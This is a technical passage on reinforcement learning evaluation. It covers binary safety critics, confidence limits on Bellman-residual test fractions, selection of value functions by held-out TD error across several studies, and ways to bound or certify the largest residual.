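Some safety critics, which are learned functions that estimate whether a state and action lead to failure, give only a yes or a no. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study such a critic for deterministic environments with a finite number of actions. Its correct value b(s, a) is 1 if failure is unavoidable after the action and 0 if the agent can still avoid failure forever. For a car that is one metre from a wall at 100 miles per hour, for example, the value is 1 for every action. The correct values satisfy

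b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min b(s′, a′), with the minimum over all actions a′ in s′.

Here i(s) is 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 otherwise. An action is therefore unsafe if the agent has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe.

Both sides of the equation are 0 or 1, so the absolute residual is also 0 or 1, and every tolerance below 1 gives the same satisfied fraction. The mean absolute residual is 1 minus this fraction. The table shows that two useless critics can score very well on a log in which one transition in a thousand starts in a failure state.

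| Critic | Backup outside failure states | Backup in failure states | Satisfied fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything unsafe (1) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Calls everything safe (0) | 0 | 1 | 99.9% |

The second result can be even worse if the program ends an episode as soon as the agent enters a failure state, as many programs do. The last recorded transition then leads into that state, and no transition starts there. The flag i(s) is therefore 0 throughout the log, and the critic that assigns every state a safe value is within the tolerance on 100% of the transitions. The evaluator can prevent this by adding an entry for each failure state that the log reaches.

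The equation has several solutions because it has no discount factor. Suppose that a robot can stand still on safe ground or step into a pit. Stepping into the pit has the value 1, so the equation for standing still is

b(ground, stay) = min( b(ground, stay), 1 ).

Both 0 and 1 satisfy the equation. In a discounted problem with zero reward, the corresponding equation would be Q = γQ, which only Q = 0 satisfies. Without discounting, a value function can label a whole loop "unsafe" and still satisfy the equation, even if the loop never comes near the pit.

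Castellano and colleagues prove that every solution of the equation, except the function that labels everything unsafe, identifies a set of states in which the agent can remain forever without failure and which it can't enter from outside. A critic that satisfies the equation at every state and action may therefore label some safe actions unsafe, but it never labels a dangerous action safe. This guarantee doesn't extend to a critic that satisfies the equation on 99.9% of a log. For example, the critic that labels everything safe is wrong about every dangerous action, but in the log it violates the equation only in the failure states.

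An evaluator can exclude the all-unsafe solution by adding state-action pairs that are known to be safe, such as those near a stable resting position or on trajectories of a trusted controller. One such pair is enough, because the all-unsafe critic labels it 1 and the correct label is 0, but it may not be enough to identify the correct critic. Suppose there are two rooms with no door between them, each with safe ground and a pit. The equation has four solutions, because a critic can label the ground in each room safe or unsafe independently of the other. A known-safe pair in the first room leaves two solutions, so the second room needs its own pair. If the agent can walk between the rooms in both directions, one pair determines the labels in both.

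Castellano and colleagues train their network on known-safe pairs and recorded transitions whose backup is unsafe. They train until the network reproduces all the labels, recompute the backups and repeat until nothing changes. They report that the known-safe pairs helped to prevent a collapse into the all-unsafe solution. Recorded transitions with a safe backup never enter this training set, so perfect agreement on it doesn't show that the equation holds on the whole log. Their other checks give stronger evidence. On a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, they compared the learned safe region with one computed from the known dynamics, and they ran the resulting policy, which was safe in almost every episode. The pendulum has only two state variables, so such a comparison may be impossible for a more complex robot.

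A discount factor restores a unique solution but changes what the critic measures. For example, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a safety measure g(s) that is negative in failure states and treats a state as safe if its value is at least zero. In a deterministic environment without an adversary, its equation becomes

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min( g(s), V(s′) ), with the best action leading to s′.

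Let g be 1 before a failure and −1 from the failure onwards. A state from which failure in n steps is unavoidable then has the value 1 − 2γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, this value is positive for n = 69 or more, so the exact solution classifies a state as safe even if the agent will certainly fail 69 steps later. At γ = 0.9999, which Castellano and colleagues used for a discounted critic in their comparison, the same mistake occurs for states about 6,900 or more steps before the failure. They note that users of discounted critics therefore need stricter safety thresholds, which also rule out some safe actions.

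### The sampling error of the fraction

Even with a well-chosen tolerance, the measured satisfied fraction is only an estimate, because another log from the same source could contain a different number of violations. If the n test transitions are independent, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains the violation rates compatible with the observed count. At 95% confidence, it excludes a rate if, at that rate, the probability of at least as many violations as observed, or of at most as many, is below 2.5%. For 10 violations in 10,000 transitions, the interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%, so the true satisfied fraction could be between 99.82% and 99.95%.

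The common approximation based on the normal distribution fails when there are no violations, because it gives an interval of zero width. The exact calculation still works. If the violation rate is p, the probability of no violations in n independent transitions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't exclude at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

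A test of 10,000 transitions that finds no violations is therefore compatible with a violation rate of up to about 0.03%. To show that violations occur in fewer than one in a million transitions, the evaluator would need about three million independent transitions without a violation. Each violation found raises the upper limit on the violation rate.

| Violations in 10,000 independent transitions | Upper limit on the violation rate, 95% confidence |
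|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.047% |
| 2 | 0.063% |
| 5 | 0.105% |
| 10 | 0.170% |

These limits assume that the evaluator fixed the tolerance in advance. An evaluator who chooses it after seeing the curve needs limits that hold for all tolerances at once. For 10,000 independent transitions, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points around the whole curve, which is too wide to distinguish a satisfied fraction of 99.9% from one of 99%.

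Transitions from the same trajectory are not independent. If a robot slips, the next twenty transitions may all violate the tolerance for the same reason. Similarly, a thousand transitions of steady walking provide little more evidence than the first hundred. With m transitions per trajectory and a correlation of ρ between the violations within a trajectory, n transitions provide roughly as much evidence as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 100 trajectories of 100 transitions and ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 transitions provide as much evidence as about 900 independent ones.

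The evaluator usually doesn't know the correlation and can't estimate it from a log without violations, so it is safer to count trajectories. If none of 100 independent trajectories contains a violation, up to 3% of all trajectories may still contain one. Since every transition in such a trajectory could be a violation, the upper limit for transitions is also 3%, which is 100 times the 0.03% that the simple rule gives for 10,000 transitions. Clustering also matters when the log contains violations. If ten violations in a log of 100 trajectories all come from one trajectory, the exact interval for the share of affected trajectories is 0.03% to 5.4%, compared with 4.9% to 17.6% if they come from ten different trajectories.

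An evaluator who can run the policy can avoid the dependence between transitions by testing only one per run. After each step, the program ends the run with probability 1 − γ and tests the transition just made. If the episode ends on its own before then, the run counts as a pass, because there are no further residuals. The tested transitions are independent if the runs are, and they are distributed according to the discounted visits from the start. At γ = 0.99, a run averages at most 100 steps, so 10,000 tests take at most a million steps on average.

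Suppose all 10,000 tests satisfy a tolerance of 0.01. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of the discounted visits violate it. If no residual can exceed 10, the mean absolute value error at the start is at most (0.01 + 0.0003 × 10)/0.01 = 1.3. If residuals can reach 1,000, the bound rises to 31. If the residuals are unbounded, the test gives no bound on the value error.

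## Comparing value functions by their mean held-out residual

A developer usually has many value functions to choose from, because one training run can save dozens of checkpoints and every change to the network or the learning rate produces more. If the developer can't run the policies to see which works best, they need a score that can be computed from logged data. The mean residual is an obvious candidate. The developer computes it for every function on the same held-out transitions and keeps the function with the lowest mean. Most studies of this practice average the squared residuals, so the means below are of squared residuals unless stated otherwise.

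For this purpose the mean need not be close to the value error. It only has to put a good candidate first.

### What a low mean guarantees

Zitovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for finite sets of states and actions. Suppose that each state–action pair makes up at least a share ψ of the data, and that the root mean square residual in the best-policy equation is at most ε. Then

root mean square value error ≤ ε / (√ψ · (1 − γ)),

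return lost by acting on the values ≤ 2ε / (ψ · (1 − γ)²).

If the evaluator has only an estimate of the residual, the estimation error adds to ε.

The limits are very loose. With 1,000 equally frequent pairs, γ = 0.99 and a root mean square residual of 0.01, the value error could be as large as 32, and the limit on the lost return is 200,000. The limits also don't rank the candidates. A function with a tiny residual can't be very bad, but if one function has a residual of 1 and another has a residual of 2, either could be better. The limit on the lost return is looser than the limit on the value error, so Zitovsky and colleagues expect the residual to follow the value error more closely than the quality of the policy.

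They use the conditions of the proof to derive three possible reasons why earlier attempts at selection failed. The earlier researchers may have estimated the residual badly, the log may have contained too little variety, or all the candidates may have had large residuals.

In 2011, Farahmand and Szepesvári proposed BErMin, a selection method with theoretical guarantees. It estimates an upper bound on the mean squared residual, using a regression on separate data to predict the backup. Zitovsky and colleagues object that it requires tight bounds on the regression's error, which are rarely available in practice, and that nobody had tested how well it selects value functions. In *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lee, Tucker and colleagues also consider its assumptions too restrictive.

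### Comparing networks on the same targets

Lee and colleagues' method, ModBE, chooses among nested model classes rather than ranking arbitrary functions. These classes are sets of functions where each set contains the previous one, such as linear functions of 5, 10 and 20 features. A small class may be unable to represent the right values, while a large one needs more data.

ModBE starts with the smallest class and trains a value function on 80% of the data. It then computes the sampled backups of that function and fits each larger class to these targets. On the remaining 20%, it compares the squared errors of the original function and the new fits. If a larger class has a lower error by more than a set margin, ModBE moves up one class and starts again. Otherwise it keeps the current class.

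Because the classes share the same targets, the targets' variance adds the same amount to each class's held-out error. If the variance is 1 and two classes have mean squared errors of 0.30 and 0.05 against the backup, their held-out errors are 1.30 and 1.05. The difference of 0.25 doesn't depend on the variance.

Besides nesting, the guarantee mainly requires that the data cover everything any policy can reach, with a bounded density ratio, and that at least one class be complete, meaning it contains the backup of each of its own functions. ModBE then loses about as little return as if the developer had known the smallest complete class in advance. If no class is complete, the guarantee is weaker and has an extra term for the part of the backups that the classes can't represent.

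The margin in the proof is too large to use directly. Suppose a task has ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and 10,000 transitions per step, and the larger of the two function classes has 1,000 functions. At a failure probability of 10%, the margin is then more than 70, while no squared error can exceed 121. A developer would have to set a smaller margin by judgement or experiment.

In simulation, both ModBE and a simpler hold-out comparison matched the best class on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. On MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, ModBE did better than the hold-out comparison, but neither reliably found the best class.

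ModBE can't compare checkpoints or functions from unrelated algorithms. Xie and Jiang's BVFT method (2021) can, but its guarantee improves more slowly with data. Halving the limit on the lost return takes 16 times as much data with BVFT, compared with four times as much with ModBE. BVFT also requires better coverage.

### Held-out TD error during training

The strongest experimental case for the plain TD error comes from agents that are still collecting data. SAC, an algorithm that trains a policy and a Q-function together, often gets worse when it makes more updates per step of new data, even though extra updates should in theory extract more from the same data. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*.

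They concentrated on fish-swim, the simulated swimming task where the damage was greatest. They trained SAC on the recorded run of another, successful agent to rule out poor exploration, and shuffled that recording to rule out changes in the data over time. Performance still fell as the number of updates rose. The TD error also mostly fell on the training data, but it increased on held-out transitions.

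They then used four measures to choose among 1, 3, 9 and 20 updates per step, and ranked each choice by the return it achieved. Rank 1 is the best of the four settings, and choosing at random would give an average rank of 2.5.

| Measure used for the choice | Average rank, fish-swim | Average rank, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out TD error | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| Training TD error | 2.44 | 1.70 |
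| Bias of the values relative to the true values | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| Difference in value between the policy's actions and the recorded ones | 2.28 | 1.82 |

On fish-swim, the held-out TD error is far better than the alternatives. Averaged over seven tasks, it leads the training TD error by 0.10, but each average has a standard error of about 0.05, so this is weak evidence of any difference. If fish-swim is one of the seven, as the description of the results suggests, the averages over the other six are 1.65 for the held-out error and 1.58 for the training error. The claim that held-out error is the better guide in general therefore depends heavily on fish-swim.

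Li and colleagues also point out a problem with comparing separate training runs. TD errors grow with the rewards, so an agent that has learned to earn more will usually have larger errors than one that has learned nothing. If rewards and values are ten times larger and the relative accuracy is the same, the mean squared TD error is 100 times larger. Choosing the run with the lowest error could therefore favour the agent that has made the least progress.

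AVTD trains several agents on one shared pool of data, each with a different form of regularisation (a technique that discourages overfitting). It chooses the agent with the lowest held-out TD error to act and adds that agent's experience to the pool. On 13 simulated tasks, AVTD had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, against 3.60 for the best fixed choice of regularisation. When the researchers selected by training TD error instead on fish-swim, they got the agent without regularisation, which performed worse. On acrobot-swingup, where a two-link arm has to swing upright, AVTD settled on an inferior choice.

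These results support using the held-out TD error to adjust training. They give weaker support for using it to choose among finished functions from a fixed log, because in AVTD each choice changes the data that all the agents learn from. The agents are also tested on the same transitions but against different targets, because each agent's targets come from a delayed copy of its own network.

### Moving targets

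Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, show how much these targets matter. They trained Q-networks with hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 units and varied the batch size, the number of transitions averaged in each update. On a task where a simulated humanoid must crawl, wider networks had lower TD errors on both training and held-out data. Larger batches lowered the training error at every width, but in the networks of 256 and 512 units they left the held-out error unchanged or raised it. Wider networks could use much larger batches before this happened.

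Here the small networks had a low training error and a high held-out error, a pattern that in ordinary supervised learning suggests a model is too large for its data. Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting and attribute it to the targets. A small network can't adjust its value for one situation without also changing its values for others. These unwanted changes enter the targets each time the delayed copy is updated, and a larger batch makes the network fit the poor targets more closely.

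To test this explanation, they added a passive critic, a second network that learns to predict the main network's targets but doesn't affect them. The passive critic had a high held-out error when the main network was small, regardless of the critic's own size. When the main network had 2,048 units, passive critics of 512 or 1,024 units could predict its targets quite well. So the quality of the targets mattered more than the capacity of the network fitted to them.

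A difference in held-out TD error between two candidates can come from the fit, the targets or both. A fall in the error during training doesn't prove that the values have become more accurate, since the targets may have become easier to predict. Fu and colleagues define TD-overfitting by a rise in held-out TD error, so their claim that this error predicts TD-overfitting isn't independent evidence about value error.

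Small differences in the error may not matter for the return. Fu and colleagues used these findings to build a rule for the best batch size. Runs with batches two to eight times larger than the rule recommends needed only 18% to 19% more data to reach the same performance.

### Selection from a fixed log

By 2023, the plain TD error on fixed logs had a reputation as a poor predictor of a value function's accuracy. Zitovsky and colleagues cite Irpan and colleagues (2019) and Paine and colleagues (2020) for this finding. Many researchers preferred to estimate each candidate policy's return. Zitovsky and colleagues name fitted Q-evaluation as the method with the best results among those that do this without a learned model of the environment, citing, among others, Tang and Wiens (2021), who studied selection for healthcare.

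Zitovsky and colleagues argued that the problem was often the estimator. They ranked candidates by the mean squared residual from their regression method, Supervised Bellman Validation, instead of the mean squared TD error. On the smaller tasks, they chose the regression model separately for each candidate, from options such as polynomials and random forests.

The first test of the idea used an artificial environment with four continuous state variables and adjustable noise. The 30 candidates were the true Q-function and 29 functions learned from a small dataset. As the noise increased, selection by TD error quickly got worse, while selection by the corrected criterion remained stable.

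In the same environment, choosing the function with the lowest mean squared residual worked poorly when all the candidates had high residuals, and a better estimator would not fix this. The researchers approximated the true mean squared residual from thousands of additional trajectories and called it high if it exceeded that of a function that is zero everywhere. Among the functions with high residuals, the one with the lowest residual had a return of 0.185, while the highest return was 0.953. When the candidates included functions with low residuals, the top choices all had returns close to the optimum.

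One established test problem is to keep a bicycle upright, with little noise and a penalty for falling as the only reward. Another simulates a clinical trial with 30 patients, 25 time steps and very noisy outcomes. As expected, the plain TD error selected well on the bicycle problem and much worse on the trial, whereas the corrected criterion worked on both.

Importance sampling, which estimates returns, also had difficulties with the bicycle log. It reweights the recorded rewards by how likely the candidate policy was to take the recorded actions. The logged actions were chosen at random from nine options, so a recorded sequence has about a 1 in 3.5 billion chance of matching a given deterministic policy for ten steps. Most falls came after nearly 100 steps, so almost every policy received the same estimate of zero.

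How well fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies depended on its own settings. On a scale from 0 for the worst policies to 1 for the best, the three bicycle policies it ranked highest averaged 0.88 with one setting and 0.24 with another. For the clinical trial, the corresponding averages were 0.98 and 0. In three of four cases, it gave the top rank to the candidates trained with the same algorithm and settings as its own.

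The largest test used 12 datasets from four Atari games, each with 10 million training and 2.5 million held-out transitions. For three of the games, the candidates were 50 checkpoints from each of two versions of DQN, one with a shallow network and one with a deep one. For Pong, they came only from the shallow version. In the table, 100% means that a method selected the five best policies, and 0% means that it selected the five worst.

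| Game | Corrected criterion | Mean squared TD error | Importance sampling | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% | 87% | 66% | 98% |
| Breakout | 81% | 64% | 37% | 41% |
| Asterix | 69% | 60% | 43% | 53% |
| Seaquest | 65% | 47% | 24% | 34% |

The corrected criterion beat the TD error on average in every game, by between 8 and 18 percentage points. With three datasets per game, the evidence for any one game is thin, and only on Seaquest did the results of the two methods not overlap. The table is also better news for the plain TD error than its reputation suggests, since it beat importance sampling everywhere and fitted Q-evaluation in three games. (Fitted Q-evaluation took about two weeks per dataset, so the researchers ran it on only one dataset per game.)

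Low residuals mattered here too. The shallow networks had large residuals at every checkpoint, and when they were the only candidates, the corrected criterion selected functions much worse than the best one available. Zitovsky and colleagues found better candidates by improving the network itself. On one Seaquest dataset, they trained a DQN agent with each of four network designs, then fitted the same four designs to the sampled backups of a single Q-function. The order by held-out prediction error was exactly the order by return:

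| Network design | Held-out prediction error | Return of the DQN agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 0.097 | 7,169 |
| IMPALA | 0.089 | 8,691 |
| Moderately deep | 0.079 | 18,337 |
| Deep | 0.065 | 22,573 |

As in ModBE, all the networks had to predict the same targets, so noise and reward scale couldn't affect the order. Four designs on one dataset are too few to establish a rule, but the comparison is cheap and needs no access to the environment. (The researchers did use the game to decide when to stop training each agent.)

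The method can't yet select among actor-critic algorithms such as SAC, which train a separate policy network, and its guarantee fails when the log leaves out states or actions. The Atari results don't show how well the criterion ranks all the candidates. To save computing time, the researchers stopped evaluating checkpoints once the top five had stayed the same for five checkpoints in a row, so they couldn't calculate a correlation with the returns.

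### Why the results differ

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they ranked different candidates against different standards.

| Study | Candidates | Standard | Test transitions | Result for a lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimoto and colleagues | Three training methods | Value error | Mostly held-out data | Often the less accurate function |
| Li and colleagues | Four update ratios of one algorithm | Return | Held-out data from another agent's run | Much better choices on one task, a slight advantage on average |
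| Lee and colleagues | Nested model classes | Return | Held-out part of the log | Best class on CartPole but not on MountainCar |
| Zitovsky and colleagues | Checkpoints and settings, mostly of one algorithm per task | Return | Held-out part of the log | Good choices with little noise, worse ones with more noise |

Much of the difference between the studies' results comes from the kind of candidate they compared. Fujimoto and colleagues found the reversed order when they compared a method that minimises residuals directly with methods that don't, but functions from a single method were in roughly the right order on the expert's own transitions. In the other three studies, most comparisons were within one family. Zitovsky and colleagues included a few functions trained to minimise squared TD errors among their bicycle and clinical-trial candidates, and selection by the corrected criterion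 still worked well, so mixing methods doesn't always ruin the selection.

The data also matter, since even within one method the order reversed when Fujimoto and colleagues tested on transitions from a slightly noisier policy. In the bicycle and clinical-trial logs, a random policy had tried every action, which is close to the coverage that the theory requires. None of these selection experiments uses a log from a single careful operator, which would be a much harder case.

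Return is also a less strict standard than value error. A value function with a constant offset, or with poor values in rarely visited states, may still produce a policy with a high return. A selector that does well by this standard has found a good policy, but the selected function's values may still be useless as forecasts. Zitovsky and colleagues measured the Atari returns without discounting, while the residuals concern discounted values, so the two measures referred to slightly different objectives.

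### When a lower mean identifies the better function

A lower mean is good evidence when the candidates share a training method, reward scale and discount factor, and are tested on the same held-out transitions, which must cover what the candidate policies would do. In a noisy environment, the evaluator must also estimate the residual itself or give all candidates the same targets. The lowest mean also has to be low in absolute terms. The function that is zero everywhere is an easy reference point, because its residual is minus the expected reward.

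The last condition matters even with perfect data, as an invented example shows. A robot chooses at the start between corridor A and corridor B. Each corridor takes 100 steps, and there is no discounting or randomness. The last step of A earns 10, and all other rewards are 0. The true value is therefore 10 throughout A and 0 throughout B. The log contains each of the 200 transitions once.

The first candidate gives 0 to every step in A and 1 to every step in B. The second alternates between 0.5 too high and 0.5 too low in both corridors. The third does the same with errors of 0.02.

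| Function | Mean absolute residual | Mean squared residual | Mean absolute value error | Corridor chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5 | Tie |
| First candidate | 0.055 | 0.505 | 5.5 | B (wrong) |
| Second candidate | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.5 | A (right) |
| Third candidate | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.02 | A (right) |

A developer who has only the first two candidates would choose the first by either mean, although it has 11 times the value error of the second and earns nothing. The first candidate's errors cancel in the residual at every step except the last one in each corridor. The second candidate would have earned 10, but its errors change sign at each step, which makes the residual 1 almost everywhere. Neither candidate has a lower mean than the zero function, so the developer has reason not to trust this ranking.

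The third candidate has the lowest mean by either measure, and in this example a mean below 0.05 guarantees that a function chooses A. A function prefers B only if its value errors at the start add up to at least 10 in absolute size. Without discounting, each of these errors is the sum of the residuals along its corridor, so the 200 absolute residuals must also add up to at least 10, and their mean must be at least 0.05.

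## Bounding the largest residual

An upper bound on the largest residual over all states limits how much reward a controller can lose by acting on the learned values. No log of sampled transitions can establish this bound, even if its mean residual is low, because a state missing from the log may have a large residual. An evaluator who needs the bound has to prove it from the network's weights and a model of the environment.

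### What the true maximum guarantees

The earlier limit on a controller's loss applies to the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest learned value. If no residual in the Bellman optimality equation exceeds ε in absolute size, this policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy, from any state. Researchers usually trace this bound to *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (Williams and Baird, 1994).

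The proof uses the earlier result that the learned values are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true values of both the greedy policy and the best policy. In any state, the loss is the best policy's true value for the best action minus the greedy policy's true value for the action it chose. Replacing both with learned values changes the difference by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The new difference can't be positive, because the greedy policy chose the action with the highest learned value.

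A less direct argument starts from the value error. Singh and Yee present a result by Bertsekas that the greedy policy's loss is bounded when the learned values closely approximate the best policy's values. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give the bound as 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the state values. That error can be as large as ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest residual, so combining the two steps gives a bound of 2γε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 198, while the direct bound is 2.

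Some functions reach the direct bound. One example is the function that is zero everywhere, in a task with one state and two actions, where one action gives a reward of ε per step and the other gives −ε. Its residuals are −ε and +ε, and it ranks the actions equally. If the controller breaks the tie by choosing the second action, it loses exactly 2ε/(1 − γ).

For other functions, the bound is far larger than the actual loss. The cautious policy's values for the can-collecting robot have a largest residual of 2.4 in the best-policy equation, which gives a bound of 24 at γ = 0.8. No policy for this robot can lose more than 12.5, the highest value in the task. The actual loss is zero, because the greedy policy for these values has the robot search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low, as the best policy does.

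The signs of the residuals give a tighter limit. If every signed residual lies between a lowest value and a highest value, the same proof gives

return lost ≤ (highest residual − lowest residual) / (1 − γ).

The robot's residuals lie between −2.4 and 0, so this limit on the loss is 12 instead of 24. If a function is 100 too high everywhere, all its residuals are equal and the limit is zero, whereas the limit based on absolute residuals would be 200 at γ = 0.99.

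### When the loss shrinks with the square of the residual

In some continuous control problems, the loss falls faster than the residual. Duan and Wainwright (2024), in *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?*, study tasks with H steps and no discounting. They start from a known inequality, in which the loss is at most the difference between two expected sums of backup minus Q-value, the first along the best policy's path and the second along the greedy policy's path. If both policies visit nearly the same situations, the sums nearly cancel.

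In a stable problem, a small error in the Q-function changes the greedy policy's actions slightly, and these changes alter later situations only in proportion. The difference in visits is then proportional to the residual, and the inequality multiplies it by the residual again. If ε limits the residual at each step, this gives

return lost ≤ c · H³ · ε²,

where c is a constant for given degrees of stability. Halving the residual therefore cuts the limit to a quarter. With c = 1 and H = 100, residuals of 0.01 give a limit of 100, which is worse than the ordinary limit of 2Hε = 2. Residuals of 0.0001 give 0.01, which is half the ordinary limit.

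The result requires a Q-function close to the best policy's. Its ε is also a root mean square along the best policy's path, not the true maximum. Stability is plausible for a robot arm that applies slightly too much torque, but not for a car at the edge of a cliff.

Duan and Wainwright tested the prediction on a noisy version of MountainCar with continuous actions. They trained policies on 36,315 to 442,413 samples and ran 80 trials at each sample size. For the larger datasets, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent of n was −1.08 to −0.91, whereas the conventional analysis predicts −0.5. The result supports the squared relation only indirectly, because they varied the amount of data and not the residual.

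### Residuals that are never positive

Often only one direction of error is dangerous. An engineer who approves a policy when its estimated value exceeds some threshold needs to know that the estimate isn't too high. The value error is the discounted sum of expected residuals along the policy's path. If Q is nowhere above its backup for that policy, no residual is positive, so Q never overstates the policy's value, however large the negative residuals are. If some residuals are positive but none exceeds η, the overstatement is at most η/(1 − γ).

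If Q is nowhere above its best-policy backup, the greedy policy is guaranteed to earn at least Q, because its fixed-policy equation has the same backups. For example, the cautious policy's values have no positive residuals in the best-policy equation, so the greedy policy earns at least these values. For searching on a high battery, the learned value is 10 and the greedy policy earns 12.5.

If Q is instead nowhere below its best-policy backup, no policy can earn more than Q. Duan and Wainwright describe how learning methods use both conditions. Pessimistic methods, which learn from a fixed log, keep Q at or below its backup with high probability to guard against inflated values where data are scarce. Optimistic methods keep Q at or above its backup to encourage exploration.

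A function can pass a one-sided test without being useful. The zero function also passes, because none of the robot's expected rewards is negative. The condition must also hold at every state–action pair the policy can reach. At γ = 0.99, a single pair with a residual of +10 adds 1,000 to the value if the policy repeats it forever.

### Why the sampled maximum is not an upper bound

If the evaluator has computed residuals rather than noisy TD errors, the sampled maximum is a lower bound on the true maximum. It doesn't give an upper bound, because the sample can miss the largest residuals. For example, if the value function is badly wrong in a region that accounts for one in 100,000 transitions, the probability that n independent test transitions all miss that region is 0.99999ⁿ.

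| Independent test transitions | Probability that none comes from the faulty region |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% |

The third row applies the 3/n rule in reverse. If the source of the test transitions never enters the region, no number of transitions is enough.

Adding transitions to a log can raise the sampled maximum but never lower it, so a function tested on a million transitions will tend to look worse than one tested on 10,000. With noisy TD errors, the sampled maximum tends to grow with the size of the log even for the true Q-function. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, the true Q-function's largest absolute TD error is typically 2.7 in 100 transitions, 4.0 in 10,000 and 5.0 in a million.

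A single bad record can also determine the result. If a sensor reports a reward of 500 instead of 5, a perfect value function has a TD error of −495 on that transition. The evaluator should therefore inspect the largest errors individually. With a simulator, the evaluator can return to the 20 transitions with the largest TD errors and draw 100 new next states for each. This takes 2,000 simulated steps, whereas doing the same for every transition in a log of 10,000 would take a million. The evaluator should average the TD errors over only the new next states, because these transitions were selected partly for their large noise.

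### High quantiles and deliberate search

A high quantile is less sensitive to single records than the maximum is. The 99.9th percentile, for example, is the value that only 0.1% of the absolute residuals exceed. It does not tend to rise as the log grows, and one false reward among 10,000 hardly affects it. When failures are rare, however, the result depends on the chosen level. In the log described at the start, which has ten residuals of 20, the 99th percentile is 0.01 and the 99.95th is 20.

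The sampled maximum is an upper confidence limit on a quantile of the residuals. After testing 10,000 independent transitions, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of transitions from the same source have a residual above the sampled maximum. The test does not bound the size of those residuals.

A deliberate search can find large residuals that random samples are unlikely to contain. The search, called projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a logged state, changes it in small steps that increase the absolute residual, and keeps it within a permitted distance of the original. The log contains no next states for the altered states, so computing their backups requires a simulator or a model of the dynamics.

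Any residual the search finds is a lower bound on the maximum over the states searched. Failing to find a large residual doesn't show that none exists, because the program may have stopped at a small local peak. The program may also find states that can't occur, such as one whose camera image contradicts its recorded joint angles, so the evaluator has to check whether the system could reach the states it finds.

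| Method | What the result establishes | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled maximum | The true maximum is at least this large | Recorded transitions with little or no noise |
| High quantile | Few transitions from the same source have larger residuals | Many independent transitions |
| Search for large residuals | The true maximum is at least this large, often with a higher figure | A way to compute backups for new states |
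| Certified bound | The true maximum in a stated region is at most this large | The network's weights and a model of the dynamics |

### Proving a limit for every state

One way to certify a bound is to compute the residual on a grid and limit how much it can change between grid points. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs. If the absolute residual is at most ρ at every grid point, and every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, then

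true maximum ≤ ρ + K · τ.

In *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) use this approach to prove that a learned controller will bring a system into a target region and eventually keep it there. They train a network V whose expected value must fall at every step while V is above a set level, which is a one-sided Bellman condition without discounting. If V falls by at least d per step on average, the expected number of steps until it drops below that level is at most V/d.

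Their program checks at each grid point that the expected fall is greater than K · τ, with

K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

Here L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. Moving the state by 1 changes V by at most L_V. It also changes the action by at most L_π, so the next state moves by at most L_f · (L_π + 1), and V at the next state changes by at most L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1). If all three constants are 2, K is 14, and a grid with τ = 0.01 requires a margin of 0.14. The constant for a Bellman residual also includes the reward's Lipschitz constant, and its next-state term is multiplied by γ. A reward that jumps, such as a penalty for falling, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the states near the jump need separate treatment.

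The number of grid points rises steeply with the number of state variables. Ansaripour and colleagues measure distance as the sum of the differences in all variables. If each variable runs from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.01, a regular grid has 10,000 points for two variables, 1.6 billion for four and about 730 trillion for six.

Interval propagation covers a whole cell of the grid at once. The program starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of every neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range for the output. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y and replaces negative results with zero. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x − y lies between −1 and 2, and the neuron's output lies between 0 and 2.

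The ranges are valid but can be much too wide, which is a particular problem for Bellman residuals. Suppose the program finds a range of 99 to 101 for the Q-value in a cell and the same range for the next Q-value, with no reward and γ = 0.99. The residual then lies between 99 − 0.99 × 101 = −0.99 and 101 − 0.99 × 99 = 2.99. If the network outputs 100 everywhere, the residual is 1. The calculation treats the two values as independent, so it loses the cancellation between them. Smaller cells narrow the range but take more computing time.

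Ansaripour and colleagues combine both techniques. They use interval propagation to find the cells where the condition has to hold. They also divide the possible random disturbances into cells and use interval propagation to bound the expected next value. When a grid point fails the check, they add it to the training data and train the network again. On the task of balancing a pendulum upright, the function failed after the first round and passed after the fourth.

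### A certificate for reachable sets

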